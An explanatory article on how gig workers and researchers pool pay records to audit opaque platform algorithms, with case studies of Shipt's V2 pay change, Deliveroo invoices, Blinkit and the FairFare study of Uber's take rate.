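# Crowdsourced audits of opaque algorithms by the people they affect

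## What it means for affected people to audit an algorithm

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an algorithm does to people, whoever carries it out. Companies use algorithms to set pay and prices, assign jobs, sort applicants and choose what people see online, and they mostly keep the rules secret. Drivers, couriers, shoppers, job applicants and app users have responded with crowdsourced audits, in which they pool their own records or run the same test together to work out how the algorithms treat them. A crowdsourced audit is also worker-led when workers or their organisers set its questions.

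Willy Solis, from Denton, Texas, had the sort of problem that leads people to audit an algorithm. In 2019 he began shopping for and delivering groceries for Shipt, a delivery company owned by the retailer Target. Shipt then paid shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods (Calacci and Pentland, 2022, *Bargaining with the Black-Box*), so a $50 order paid $8.75 before any tip. During 2020 the company replaced this formula with an algorithm that workers called V2. Shipt said that V2 took account of order size, mileage and shopping time and would match pay more closely to effort, but it did not publish the calculation. The app still showed shoppers what each order paid, but not which of the two rules had produced the figure.

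Solis thought the change had cost him a lot. He said in an account published by NELP (the National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights organisation) that shoppers were "all earning less money", and he estimated that hourly pay had fallen by nearly 30% (Modern Retail, 2020). The company said that average pay had not changed (Michigan Public, 2020).

Solis could not tell from his weekly earnings whether the new formula had cut his pay. Those earnings also depended on the number of orders, their size and the wait between them, all of which changed in 2020. The pandemic first brought a rush of orders, then so many new gig workers that Solis waited a long time for each one. He could instead compare his pay for each order with what the old formula would have paid, which anyone who knows the value of the goods can calculate. But this would show only how one shopper's pay had changed, and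 Shipt's claim was about the average across all shoppers. If two shoppers each deliver a $50 order, for which the old formula paid $8.75, V2 might pay one of them $10 and the other $7.50. The average is still $8.75, so Shipt's claim holds even though the second shopper has lost 14%.

Only someone with both records can see that. With records from a hundred shoppers, someone can count those who lost out and check whether they have anything in common, which is why Shipt's shoppers pooled screenshots of their pay. Calacci and Pentland write that such inferences "simply cannot be made in the individual context". That is a little strong for Shipt, where the old formula was public and a patient shopper could at least check his own orders. It is more accurate for a platform that never published a formula, because a worker there who is acting alone has no earlier rule to compare with.

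### The main terms

V2 is an opaque algorithm, meaning one whose rules and inputs the company keeps secret from the people subject to it. Companies usually say the secrecy protects trade secrets or intellectual property. Publishing the code would not always help much. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, which released most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers disagreed in public about what part of it did. When a rule has many variables, nobody can predict its results without feeding it data, and the harm may come from the combination of rule and data. Auditors therefore mostly examine the algorithm's outputs.

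Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pay, rate or dismiss workers. Platforms dismiss workers by deactivating them, which means closing their accounts so they can no longer get jobs. Solis temporarily lost his access after a Thanksgiving delivery ran late. He said the delay was caused by trouble with his Shipt-issued payment card and then more than half an hour on hold with the company, and that he had to take a refresher course to regain access.

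Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets a price, or a worker's pay, separately for each job, where a company might once have used a published formula. In ride-hailing, the platform sets both the passenger's price and the driver's pay, and one can change without the other. The take rate is the percentage of the customer's fare that the platform keeps. If a passenger pays $20 and the driver receives $12, the platform keeps $8, a take rate of 40%. This is easy to calculate with both numbers, but the passenger and the driver may each know only one. When they share them, they carry out a crowdsourced audit between two people. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool that collects trip records from drivers, describes Colorado drivers who calmed passengers angry about the price by showing them what the driver would get for the ride.

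Audits also differ in who runs them and whether the company consents. A company can audit its own algorithm internally, or outsiders can run an external audit with or without its consent. Consent can give outside auditors historical data and access to the working system, but they then depend on the company's good faith. Sandvig and colleagues thought a firm might agree if it had nothing to hide. Netflix, for instance, apparently did not object when journalists at *The Atlantic* catalogued its film categories. They expected organised opposition from other firms, "particularly so from the guilty". Audits by affected people are external and usually have to proceed without the company's consent.

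Audits by affected people very often rely on data donation, in which people voluntarily hand over their own records for research. The record may be a screenshot, a file exported from the platform, or a log from a browser extension. Some projects pay for these records, so "donation" is a loose term.

### Time studies, Turkopticon and the 2014 classification

The social-science sense of "audit" dates from the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. Researchers run these experiments, but the practice of workers checking the measurements that determine their pay is older and began in factories.

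Under scientific management, the system that Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted in the early 20th century, an engineer timed each step of a job and used the average to set the expected pace of work. That pace depended on which readings the engineer kept. If five timings of one operation are 50, 52, 54, 56 and 78 seconds, the average is 58 seconds, or about 62 pieces an hour. If the engineer discards the slowest reading as abnormal, the average drops to 53 seconds, or about 68 pieces an hour, and a worker on piece rates must work faster to earn the same money.

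*The Tools of Management* (Khovanskaya, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) examines six US union manuals from 1942 to 1967. The manuals advised unions to demand the employer's original time-study readings and check them for errors. They suggested asking whether somebody else could repeat the study, whether the engineer had left out a step or made no allowance for fatigue, and why he had thrown out the slow readings. The United Auto Workers held that fumbling or dropping a part was no reason to discard a reading. Where workers had no legal right to full wage data, unions in effect ran a crowdsourced audit by circulating wage surveys among them and having union engineers try to reconstruct the incentive scheme from the answers.

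The unions ran their own time studies only as a last resort. The work was tedious and expensive, few unions had the trained staff, and the auto workers considered the method a "crooked yardstick" no matter who used it. The manuals record what union leaders recommended, which may not be what happened on the shop floor. Industrial unions could also contest a bad study through collective bargaining, an option platform workers lacked because US labour law did not count them as employees when Khovanskaya and colleagues wrote.

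Turkopticon let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pool their experiences. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where employers, called requesters, post small data tasks, such as labelling an image, and pay workers for each one. A requester could reject a worker's submission and keep it without paying. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, and a low enough rating closed off further tasks. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman report asking workers what a bill of rights for the site should contain. Of the 67 who answered, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections.

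The two then built a browser extension, which they launched in 2009. Workers rate each requester on how well it answers messages, how well it pays for the time a task takes, how fairly it approves work and how promptly it pays, and they must add a written comment. Other workers see the average ratings beside the requester's name when choosing tasks. Because workers feared retaliation, the site obscured part of each reviewer's email address. The site would have been useless without reviews, so a crowdsourcing company paid workers for the first 300. By 2016, users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters (Silberman and Irani, 2016, *Operating an Employer Reputation System*).

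Turkopticon, which ran on software that Amazon did not control, let thousands of strangers pool what they had learned about a system that gave them very little information. It is not quite an algorithm audit, because its reviews are opinions about employers and do not test Amazon's software, and a rate of pay that looks generous to a worker in India may look insulting to one in the United States.

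Sandvig and colleagues gave the field its classification in 2014. They described five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself. Companies rarely hand it over, and full disclosure could help spammers.
- In a noninvasive user audit, users answer questions about their normal dealings with a platform or share the records of them.
- In a scraping audit, a researcher's program sends the platform repeated queries and stores the results.
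- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, which lets researchers vary one trait at a time.
- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, people do the work of those programs. Paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks, such as running the same web search from different countries, and send in what they see.

They preferred the crowdsourced design partly for a legal reason. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2014 they thought a researcher's script might well break that law, while a hired person making the same clicks probably would not. They admitted that this seemed absurd.

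They had more doubts about users' own records. Nobody assigns users to conditions at random, so causes are hard to establish. A sample may also contain too few of the people the algorithm harms. People also misremember, though they thought screenshots or browser plug-ins could reduce this problem, and many later audits have relied on these tools.

Under this scheme, pooling Shipt pay records would count as a noninvasive user audit. Usage has since widened, and Calacci and colleagues speak of crowdsourcing wherever many individuals voluntarily contribute data. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO), a project at Princeton and Penn State universities that began in 2022, describes itself as a crowdsourced auditing collaboration, though the drivers who use its tool contribute job records and don't run tests. In this wider sense, a crowdsourced audit pools either records or test results from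 many people who are subject to the algorithm. The older distinction between records and tests still matters for what an audit can prove. Records show how the algorithm treated real people at work, but those people differ from one another in many ways. A well-designed test can hold most of those differences constant, but it is somewhat artificial.

### Supplying data, carrying out tests, choosing the question

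Affected people can play three roles in an audit. They can supply data, as a driver does by linking an account to a research tool and doing nothing more. They can carry out tests, such as looking up a specified product at a specified minute or posing as someone else, like a secret shopper. They can also decide what the audit will measure and what would count as unfair treatment. The same person may do all three, but many projects use only people's data or time.

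Critics of participatory audits, which involve affected people in some way, care most about the choice of question because it determines what an audit can find. As Calacci and colleagues summarise the criticism, these audits mostly look for harms in a system and improve it for its users, while participants have little say over topic or method. The audits may also burden a community with producing and maintaining data for someone else's study. Calacci and Pentland want the questions to come from workers, even when the questions have little to do with algorithms. Their examples include whether a rating system is biased against Black drivers and whether everyone gets enough break time.

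Irani (2025), in a later history also titled *Turkopticon*, reports that Mechanical Turk workers are often frustrated when outsiders with funding describe workers' conditions and wishes on their behalf. Workers have governed Turkopticon since 2019, and only they vote on its key decisions. Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability*, raise the same concern about data collectives, through which workers pool their records. They ask whose goals come first when someone gathers and analyses the data. Out of a similar concern, the unions told locals in their manuals to refuse employer-funded time-study training, since trainees would learn only management's view of time study.

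This criticism seems right to me as far as it goes, but handing over the choice is harder than it sounds.

Workers disagree with one another. In the Mechanical Turk survey, several respondents asked for a union, and several others volunteered that they wanted nothing to do with one. Organisers often choose the audit question on behalf of members who may have chosen differently. The question must also be answerable with data that can be obtained. Members of the Colorado drivers' union suspected that platforms deliberately made bonus offers hard to earn, but to record the offers, drivers would have had to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser suggested studying the take rate instead, and drivers and researchers agreed.

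### Routes to the data

The questions people can ask therefore depend on how they can get the records and who can stop them. Calacci and colleagues note that platforms have raised the price of data access and banned researchers' accounts. Companies other than the one under audit can also create obstacles. Irani and Silberman had to rebuild their extension whenever new versions of Firefox or Chrome changed the requirements for add-ons.

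The usual ways for affected people to audit an algorithm include access requests, synchronised tests and recording software. An access request is a person's legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. The organisation still compiles the answer, and Calacci and Pentland point out that such data reflect management's view of the work even when many workers pool them. In a synchronised test, many people make the same request at the same moment and compare what they are shown. Recording software runs on a participant's own device and saves what the platform displays there.

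| Route | Who holds the data | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The company has the originals; participants and auditors have the images | The company, by removing the history from its app |
| Linked accounts | The company; auditors have the copies that participants let them fetch | The company, by blocking the connection; participants, by withdrawing permission |
| Access requests | The company, until it sends the person a copy | The company, by refusing, delaying or leaving things out, unless a regulator or court compels it |
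| Synchronised tests | The testers, who note what they see, and the auditors who collect the notes | The company, by closing testers' accounts or changing what it displays |
| Recording software | Participants or auditors, depending on where the software saves its log | The company, by banning accounts or redesigning its pages; the browser maker, by changing its rules for extensions |

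## Screenshots from delivery workers

Shipt's app let shoppers scroll through their past orders but not export them. In the summer of 2020, organisers among the shoppers, helped by the non-profit worker organisation Coworker.org, asked colleagues to send screenshots instead. Shoppers sent dozens each, and the organisers typed every order into a spreadsheet. Many shoppers had hundreds of orders, which took hours to copy, and nobody had time to work out each shopper's results.

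Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated the copying with optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of text into text a computer can process. The organisers preferred a text-message bot to an upload website because many platform workers have no desktop computer and a bot looked easier to maintain. They edited the bot's messages and, after talking to shoppers one to one, agreed on the research questions with the researchers. In mid-July they began to advertise the bot, the Shipt Calculator, in worker forums and on social media.

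A shopper who had sent in at least ten orders could text back PAY to get a result. Calacci and Pentland print a sample reply, in which Shipt paid the shopper an average of $16.99 an order and used the new algorithm for 13 of 26 orders. The old formula would have paid $17.87. Another command compared the shopper's pay with that of others in the same metropolitan area, if at least ten of them had registered. The organisers wanted people to get something useful in return for their data.

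### How the Calculator told the two pay rules apart

To infer which pay rule Shipt had used for each order, the researchers calculated the pay under the old rule ($5 plus 7.5% of the value of the goods) and compared it with what Shipt had paid. They labelled the order as old-rule if the two amounts matched and as V2 if they didn't.

One order in the paper was worth $170.03, and the shopper received $17.75, exactly what the old rule gives ($5 + $12.75). Another order in the paper was worth $187.55. The old rule gives $5 + $14.07 = $19.07, but the shopper received $14.00, so this was a V2 order, and it paid $5.07 less than it would have before the change.

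The $19.07 is the order's counterfactual pay, which is what a worker would have earned for the same job under another pay rule. Comparing each V2 order's actual pay with its counterfactual pay is much better than comparing the average pay under each rule, because the goods in the order are the same. V2 orders in the data paid $13.58 on average and old-rule orders paid $12.36, but some of that $1.22 difference may only be because the V2 orders were bigger.

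By October the bot had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The character recognition sometimes dropped a digit, turning a $16 payment into $6, so Calacci and Pentland kept only orders in which base pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also removed payments above $55 before tips, orders worth more than $500, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

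### Who gained and who lost

On average, workers earned $0.57 more per order under V2 than they would have under the old rule. Calacci and Pentland describe this as an 8% rise, although 57 cents is closer to 4% of a typical order in their data. They may have averaged each worker's percentage change. About 42% of workers earned less under V2, and half of those lost at least 10%. The 42% figure comes from the paper's main results. The conclusion gives 41%, and the abstract says "almost half", which slightly overstates the share.

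Average pay rose because the winners gained more in total than the losers lost. Calacci and Pentland put the winners at almost a third of workers, which leaves about a quarter with no change. If 42 out of 100 shoppers lose $1.20 an order, 25 see no change and 33 gain $3.25, the losses total about $50 and the gains about $107, so the average rises by 57 cents. The shoppers who saw no change may be those Shipt had not yet moved to V2. If so, losers outnumbered winners among those it had moved.

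The same shoppers tended to lose pay week after week, which Coworker.org (2020) thought suspicious in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. Shipt said V2 estimated the effort in each order, and if it were merely bad at this, its errors should have fallen on everyone about equally. But steady losses would also be expected if V2 worked as Shipt said. The old rule paid by the value of the goods, so it favored shoppers who mostly carried small, expensive orders over short distances. They would lose pay every week under any rule that paid for effort. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on distance and shopping time, but besides pay records, the researchers had only each shopper's location. They found no link between the shopper's state and the change in pay.

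The researchers could at least see how Shipt introduced the new rule, V2. Some shoppers had V2 orders as early as February, others still had orders under the old rule in mid-October, and a few went back and forth between the two. The researchers found no pattern in which shoppers Shipt moved first.

Their figures for hourly pay are much less reliable. The records gave the time of each delivery but not when the shopper started work, so they counted a shift as running from the first delivery of the day to the last. On this basis, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage, before tips and expenses. The method understates hourly pay by counting breaks and any work for other apps as Shipt time, and overstates it by leaving out the time spent on the day's first order. Calacci and Pentland call the estimates rough approximations.

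### How far to trust the result

The method works only where a company once published its formula, and most of Shipt's competitors already set pay by secret algorithms. After Shipt switched to V2, the researchers could keep comparing its pay with the old formula. Coworker.org reported that in the week of 7 October, 60% of shoppers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and suggested that Shipt might be adjusting the algorithm. But the figure covers only one week, when Shipt had only just moved the last shoppers to V2.

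The bot can also misread the screenshots. The check on base pay and tip catches many misread payments, but not a misread value of the goods. If the bot had read the $170.03 order as $70.03, the old rule would have given $10.25, and the order would have counted as V2 with a false gain of $7.50.

The results held up fairly well as more data came in. Calacci's interim analysis in *Bargaining with the algorithm* used 3,475 orders from 94 workers. It also found that 41% of workers had lost, about the same share as in the final paper. Its average gain was higher, at $0.99 an order against $0.57, but a few large winners can shift that average.

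Organisers recruited the shoppers during a pay dispute, and people who thought they had lost money had more reason to send in their records. This selection bias, an error that arises when those who take part differ from those who do not, could easily have inflated the 42%. It can't explain the losses themselves, because the counterfactual comparison holds for each order no matter why the shopper sent it in. Roughly 59 of the 140 workers had lost pay per order, which is enough to show that the change hurt some shoppers, but it would take a representative sample to show that it hurt two in five of Shipt's whole workforce, which Calacci and Pentland put at 200,000.

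The Calculator measured pay per order, so it could not test Solis's estimate of how far his hourly pay had fallen.

### Shipt's reply

Shipt had made the same claim about averages since it began testing V2. Early in 2020 it told Gizmodo that pay had stayed "consistent overall" and was slightly higher in some markets. Molly Snyder, its chief communications officer, told Salon (2020) that the new system accounted for traffic, time of day and order complexity. In October, the company conceded that some orders now paid less and others more, according to Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. Snyder added that shoppers could see a guaranteed minimum, the address and the full item list before accepting an order. A month later, a spokesperson told Modern Retail that the study seemed to rest on "a very small number of self-identified individuals".

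The spokesperson was right about the sample, and the researchers' data support Shipt's claim about the average. But the shoppers were not complaining about the average. Drew Ambrogi of Coworker.org told Gizmodo that a change that cuts pay for 40% of people is "not a pay raise".

Shoppers called a three-day boycott from 17 October, with protests at the headquarters of Shipt and Target, and demanded the old formula back. Shipt did not restore it that autumn. The company had completed the move to V2 by then and was still defending it in late November. When Calacci and Pentland published in 2022, no worker group had adopted the Calculator without a researcher's involvement.

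### Deliveroo's invoices and the question of waiting time

The British food delivery company Deliveroo gave its riders better records than Shipt did. It issued invoices that listed when a rider logged in and out and every delivery in between. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) built a tool to collect these invoices, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, checked and analysed the data.

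Riders helped choose the question. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A blueprint for investigative journalism* (2021) describes an open call for stories about insecure work that drew almost 70 responses. One came from Ethan Bradley, a Deliveroo rider who knew about the union's tool and proposed using it to investigate pay. The Bureau paid him, another courier and a freelance journalist to work on the project, and it credits the riders' networks with persuading others to share invoices.

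*Deliveroo riders can earn as little as £2 an hour during shifts* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2021) covered 318 riders, almost 12,000 sessions and 34,000 hours in the 2020–21 financial year. Riders did not know exactly how Deliveroo calculated their fees, so the Bureau could not work out counterfactual pay and instead compared hourly earnings with the minimum wage. For the hours they were logged in, 41% of the riders averaged less than £8.72 an hour, the legal minimum for workers over 25. This was legal because Deliveroo treated riders as self-employed.

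Deliveroo objected to the sample and to how working time was measured. It told Employee Benefits that the claims came from a "fringe organisation" that had spoken to 0.6% of its riders, which roughly matches 318 out of 50,000. The share of low earners did depend on who sent in invoices. The Ferret's *Revealed* reported that it was 29% among the Scottish riders in the data.

The dispute over which hours to count would remain even if every rider had taken part. Deliveroo counted only the time from accepting an order to completing it, and said that pay measured this way was above the minimum wage. The Bureau counted all the time a rider was logged in. Reece Lloyd, a rider in Newcastle, once spent almost six hours logged in and received a single order, which paid £3.80. He earned about 64p an hour by the Bureau's method. If the delivery took him 20 minutes, he earned £11.40 an hour by Deliveroo's.

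Deliveroo had some grounds for its choice. Riders could turn down orders and work for other companies while logged in, so not every hour on the app was spent waiting for Deliveroo. The invoices, though, left out sessions in which a rider got no orders, which made average pay look higher than it was. But Deliveroo's measure excluded all waiting time, and Lloyd's complaint was that the company had taken on so many riders that there was too little work to go round. Taking on thousands more would not lower the hourly rate by that measure, even if every rider waited longer for orders.

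### DoorDash and the cost of doing the job

Working Washington, a workers' rights group in Seattle, also deducted workers' expenses. It analysed 229 deliveries submitted by workers across the US for DoorDash, a delivery company, and concluded that they netted $1.45 an hour. DoorDash claimed gross earnings of more than $18 an hour. The group's own gross figure was $15.76, according to Gizmodo's *DoorDash Contractors Earn Less Than Dogshit, Study Finds*, so most of the gap between $18 and $1.45 comes from the group's deductions. Truthout's *DoorDash Drivers Make an Average of $1.45 an Hour, Analysis Finds* reported that, by the group's calculation, nearly a third of the jobs lost the worker money.

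Working Washington's *The Other Half* later traced where customers' money went by matching screenshots of what customers paid with screenshots of what workers received for orders in Seattle in April 2024. DoorDash charged customers and restaurants an average of $21.10 in fees per order, on top of the price of the food. Of that, the worker received $11.07 and DoorDash kept $10.03, or 48%.

Seattle no longer has to rely on volunteers for figures like these. In April 2026 its Office of Labor Standards published a report on app-based pay. The Bridges Center's *Research Update* (2026) explains that the report was the first to use data submitted by the companies on all covered workers and offers. The office calculated one rate for time spent on jobs and another for time online, adjusting the second for expenses. The second rate averaged $15.98 an hour in the first 18 months of the city's minimum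 pay law, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research*. Outside analysts had put pay before the law as low as $3.17 an hour, but they used different methods and data, so the difference does not reliably measure the law's effect.

### Auditing pay that never had a published formula

A worker with no pay formula to check against can still compare current pay with past pay. Shopifreaks' *Edinburgh delivery riders press Deliveroo, Uber Eats, and Just Eat* (2026), citing a report in *The Guardian*, describes a Deliveroo rider in Edinburgh who has logged his own work since mid-2023. His pace has held at 3.6 to 3.8 orders an hour, while his average fee has fallen about 7%, from £3.67 to £3.42. The log is useful evidence about his earnings but ambiguous evidence about the algorithm, because Deliveroo may be paying less for the same trip or sending him on shorter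 ones.

Researchers can try to estimate the pay formula from many workers' records. In *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) tried this with a Delhi gig workers' union and riders for Blinkit, an Indian company that delivers groceries within minutes. Riders sent screenshots to a WhatsApp bot called GigSaathi. From 41 orders, the researchers estimated that an order paid about 16 rupees plus 6.4 rupees per kilometre, or about 48 rupees for a 5 km trip. Distance and time together explained 55% of the variation in pay, and the researchers attributed the rest to factors that riders never see.

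They also concluded that spending longer on an order did not reliably bring in more money. They may be right, and riders complained of unpaid time at locked gates and on staircases, but 41 orders are too few to settle it. Given the margin of error, the time spent on a 20-minute order could have raised its pay by 13 rupees or lowered it by 13. Their claim that Blinkit uses incentive payments to control when and how much people work rests on 23 weekly records, some with missing values that the researchers filled in with averages. Incentives made up about a quarter of weekly earnings in those records, but the records can't show why Blinkit offers incentives.

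The samples were small because the researchers could not keep riders involved. They had hoped for 10 to 12 regular contributors at each of five warehouses. Riders ignored the bot's reminders, left the WhatsApp groups or quit the job, and the team met new people on each visit. The researchers cut the number of warehouses to three and began taking records from any rider they could find. Many riders saw no immediate benefit, since the bot could offer little analysis until it had enough data.

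Shipt's shoppers had an easier task because their app listed past orders with the pay for each, and 47% of Calculator users sent in everything on a single day. Blinkit's app showed six months of past orders but not the pay for each, and riders using GigSaathi had to come back every week.

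## Linked driver accounts and the share of the fare Uber keeps

Drivers who use FairFare link their Uber account once, and the tool then copies their trip history and keeps it up to date, so they don't have to keep sending in records as Blinkit's riders did. Researchers built it with Colorado Independent Drivers United, a drivers' union, to find out Uber's take rate, the share of the fare the company keeps. To calculate that, they needed both the passenger's price and the driver's pay on every ride.

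### Why the drivers turned down the QR code

The researchers' first idea, in the summer of 2023, was a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan the code and enter what they had paid, drivers would enter their own pay, and the researchers would match the two entries by car and time.

The plan was technically sound, but union members saw at once that it could get drivers deactivated. A passenger might complain to Uber that the driver had brought up pay, or Uber might treat the flyer as third-party advertising, which its terms of service ban.

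One of the researchers then came across Argyle, a company that sells businesses access to gig workers' income and employment records, with the workers' permission. Its records of Uber trips included the price the passenger paid for each ride. Some drivers could already find weekly totals of what passengers paid, if they knew where to look on Uber's desktop site, but not the price of each ride. To check Argyle's figures, the researchers took several rides with a team member who drove for Uber part-time and compared the figures with what driver and passenger saw in the app. Calacci and colleagues report that the figures matched, and the union approved the new plan.

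### What a driver does

A driver opens FairFare in a web browser, names a union or other organisation if they belong to one, and consents to share data with the researchers. The driver then signs in to Uber through Argyle, which retrieves the account's full history, including pay, ratings and vehicles, and checks for new data every day. Signing up takes two or three minutes and copying the trips takes between two hours and a day, according to *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later tool that uses the same sign-up.

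Once the trip data has arrived, the driver gets a text message with a link to a short survey. The driver estimates Uber's average take rate on their fares, then says what rate would be fair and what affects the rate most. The driver sees the average, highest and lowest rates on their own rides only after answering, so the true figure cannot influence the guess.

Trip records can identify a driver even without a name, because they show where and when someone worked. The researchers kept names, contact details and account numbers in a separate table with restricted access. Drivers could see only their own records and could have them deleted. The union's organisers received slides with aggregate results but had no access to the database.

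These measures could not rule out retaliation, because Uber could still use a subpoena or court order to find out who had signed up. Argyle states in its terms that it has "no relationship" with the platforms whose data it collects, so it has no contractual duty to give Uber the names. Drivers also had to trust Argyle not to resell access to their records.

### Calculating the take rate

FairFare calculates the take rate of each ride as follows:

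Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips) × 100

The formula subtracts tips because they go to the driver and are not part of the fare that Uber divides. It also leaves out bonuses, tolls and taxes.

The Colorado data cover 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. On average, the passenger paid $24.71, the platform's fees were $7.44 and the tip was $2.82. The take rate is 30% if the $24.71 excludes the tip ($7.44 ÷ $24.71) and 34% if it includes the tip ($7.44 ÷ $21.89).

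Calacci and colleagues report that Uber keeps 30%, but the price in their figures seems to include the tip. The fees, the tip and the driver's average base pay of $13.60 add up to $23.86, close to the average price of $24.71. Without the tip, the total would be well below that price. An appendix gives the average price of the same rides as $17.99, but that must be a mistake or a different measure, since it is less than the fees and base pay combined.

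The 30% may still be correct if the researchers calculated a rate for each ride and then averaged them. Suppose Uber takes $1 from a $10 fare and $20 from a $50 fare. The two rates are 10% and 40%, which average 25%, but Uber has kept $21 out of $60, or 35%. The average rate describes a typical ride rather than Uber's share of total fares. The two figures will differ whenever Uber takes a larger or smaller percentage of expensive fares than of cheaper ones.

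Calacci and colleagues also removed all rides with a negative take rate, which pushed the result up. Uber sometimes loses money on a ride, for instance when it gives the passenger a discount but pays the driver as usual. If three $20 fares have take rates of 40%, 30% and −10%, Uber keeps $8 and $6 on the first two and loses $2 on the third. It keeps $12 out of $60, a mean rate of 20%. Without the third ride, the mean is 35%.

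Removing these rides makes sense for measuring Uber's share of the fare on rides where it takes a cut, but less so for measuring how passengers' money is divided overall, because the discounts are part of Uber's pricing. The researchers do not report how many rides they removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. It was probably larger in periods when Uber gave many discounts.

### What the Colorado rides showed

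In the survey, drivers guessed on average that Uber took 55% of their fares, when it actually took 33%. (The 33% is higher than the 30% for all rides, perhaps because it gives each driver equal weight.) The guesses may have been high because drivers had mostly learned passengers' prices from passengers who complained, and those passengers had presumably paid more than usual.

Drivers thought 21% would be fair. Uber's average rate in Colorado was higher than drivers considered fair, but among drivers elsewhere in the country who had joined FairFare, the actual rate was close to the one they thought fair. *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, therefore overstates the finding when it says Uber's rate was always above what drivers considered fair.

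Uber's share also varied widely around the average. *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that Uber took as little as 10% of some fares and as much as 80% of a few. Dalal, one of the researchers, told Schwarz that drivers struggle to keep a stable routine when they can't predict how much Uber will take. The extreme rides were also more useful to organisers than the average in their campaign for Colorado's transparency law. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that when the numbers did not support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for other ways to produce data that did.

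Uber took a larger share during surge periods, when it raises prices because demand is high. The most common take rate was about 39% on surge rides and 27% on others. The averages are much closer, at 31% for surge rides and 30% for all rides, so the most common rates make the difference look bigger than it was for the typical dollar or the typical driver. The average amounts per ride show more clearly where the extra money went:

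| Average per ride | All rides | Surge rides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's price | $24.71 | $30.64 | $5.93 |
| Platform fees | $7.44 | $10.38 | $2.94 |
| Driver's base pay | $13.60 | $13.80 | $0.20 |
| Tip | $2.82 | $3.36 | $0.54 |
| Remainder | $0.85 | $3.10 | $2.25 |

Passengers paid almost $6 more on surge rides. Half of that went to platform fees, and the driver's base pay rose by only 20 cents. The part of the price that the paper's averages leave unexplained grew by $2.25. The researchers left out bonuses, so drivers may have received some of this unexplained amount as surge bonuses from Uber.

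The evidence on airport trips is weaker. Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber keeps a larger share of these fares too, because its most common share was 28.5%, compared with 27.2% for other rides. But its average share on airport rides was 29%, slightly below the average for all rides.

Dalal said in Escalona's video *How Uber Robs Its Drivers* that preliminary research put the most common rate at about 53% for surge rides and 46% for others. The published figures are 14 and 19 percentage points lower. A change in the sample or the calculation could explain the difference, but anyone who saw only the video would greatly overestimate the result.

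The take rate rose to a peak of about 44% in 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024. The fall is surprising because Calacci and colleagues believe Uber brought "upfront pricing" to many US cities in early 2022, and many drivers blame this change for a rise in Uber's share. Upfront pricing sets drivers' pay dynamically instead of using fixed rates per mile and minute. Uber has not published when each area switched, so the researchers could not compare rides before and after the change.

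### What Uber counts as its own share

Uber does not count everything left after the driver's pay as its own share. It says on its *Weekly earnings* page that fares pay for the driver, commercial car insurance, government fees and Uber's service fee, "in that order". States require the insurance, which covers the driver and passenger during a trip. On its *Service fee* page, Uber defines the fee as what remains after the driver's earnings, third-party fees and "operational expenses". Elsewhere, it tells drivers to divide the weekly service fee by what customers paid.

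Uber's share of the fare can more than double depending on how it is defined. Suppose a passenger pays $20 before the tip, of which $11 goes to the driver, $4 to insurance, $1 to government fees and $4 to Uber. Uber would report that it kept 20%, but a driver who compares the fare with their pay would say that Uber took 45%.

The insurance makes up much of that gap, and it is a large cost in reality too. The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* reports that a study by Gridwise, a company that analyses drivers' records, put insurance at more than a fifth of the fare.

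In *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates* (2025), NELP rejects Uber's method as "one-sided" because drivers also have taxes and operating expenses, including fuel, maintenance and their own insurance, which Uber does not subtract from their share. NELP estimates that Uber and Lyft both take around 40% on average, and sometimes 65% or 70% of a single fare.

NELP is right that if Uber may subtract its costs before stating its share, drivers should be able to subtract theirs. But Uber is also right that it doesn't keep the money it pays to an insurer. The larger figure shows drivers how much of the fare goes to someone else, and the smaller one is closer to what an investor would want to know.

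Gridwise's more recent figures suggest that Uber and NELP disagree more about whether insurance counts as part of Uber's share than about the amounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber's average price was $24.62 and its platform fee was $5.30, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*. The fee was therefore 21.5% of the price, close to the 21% that Uber says it kept in the third quarter of 2025. Gridwise appears to count insurance separately from the fee. If insurance still costs about a fifth of the fare, the fee and insurance together come to just over 40%, which is NELP's estimate.

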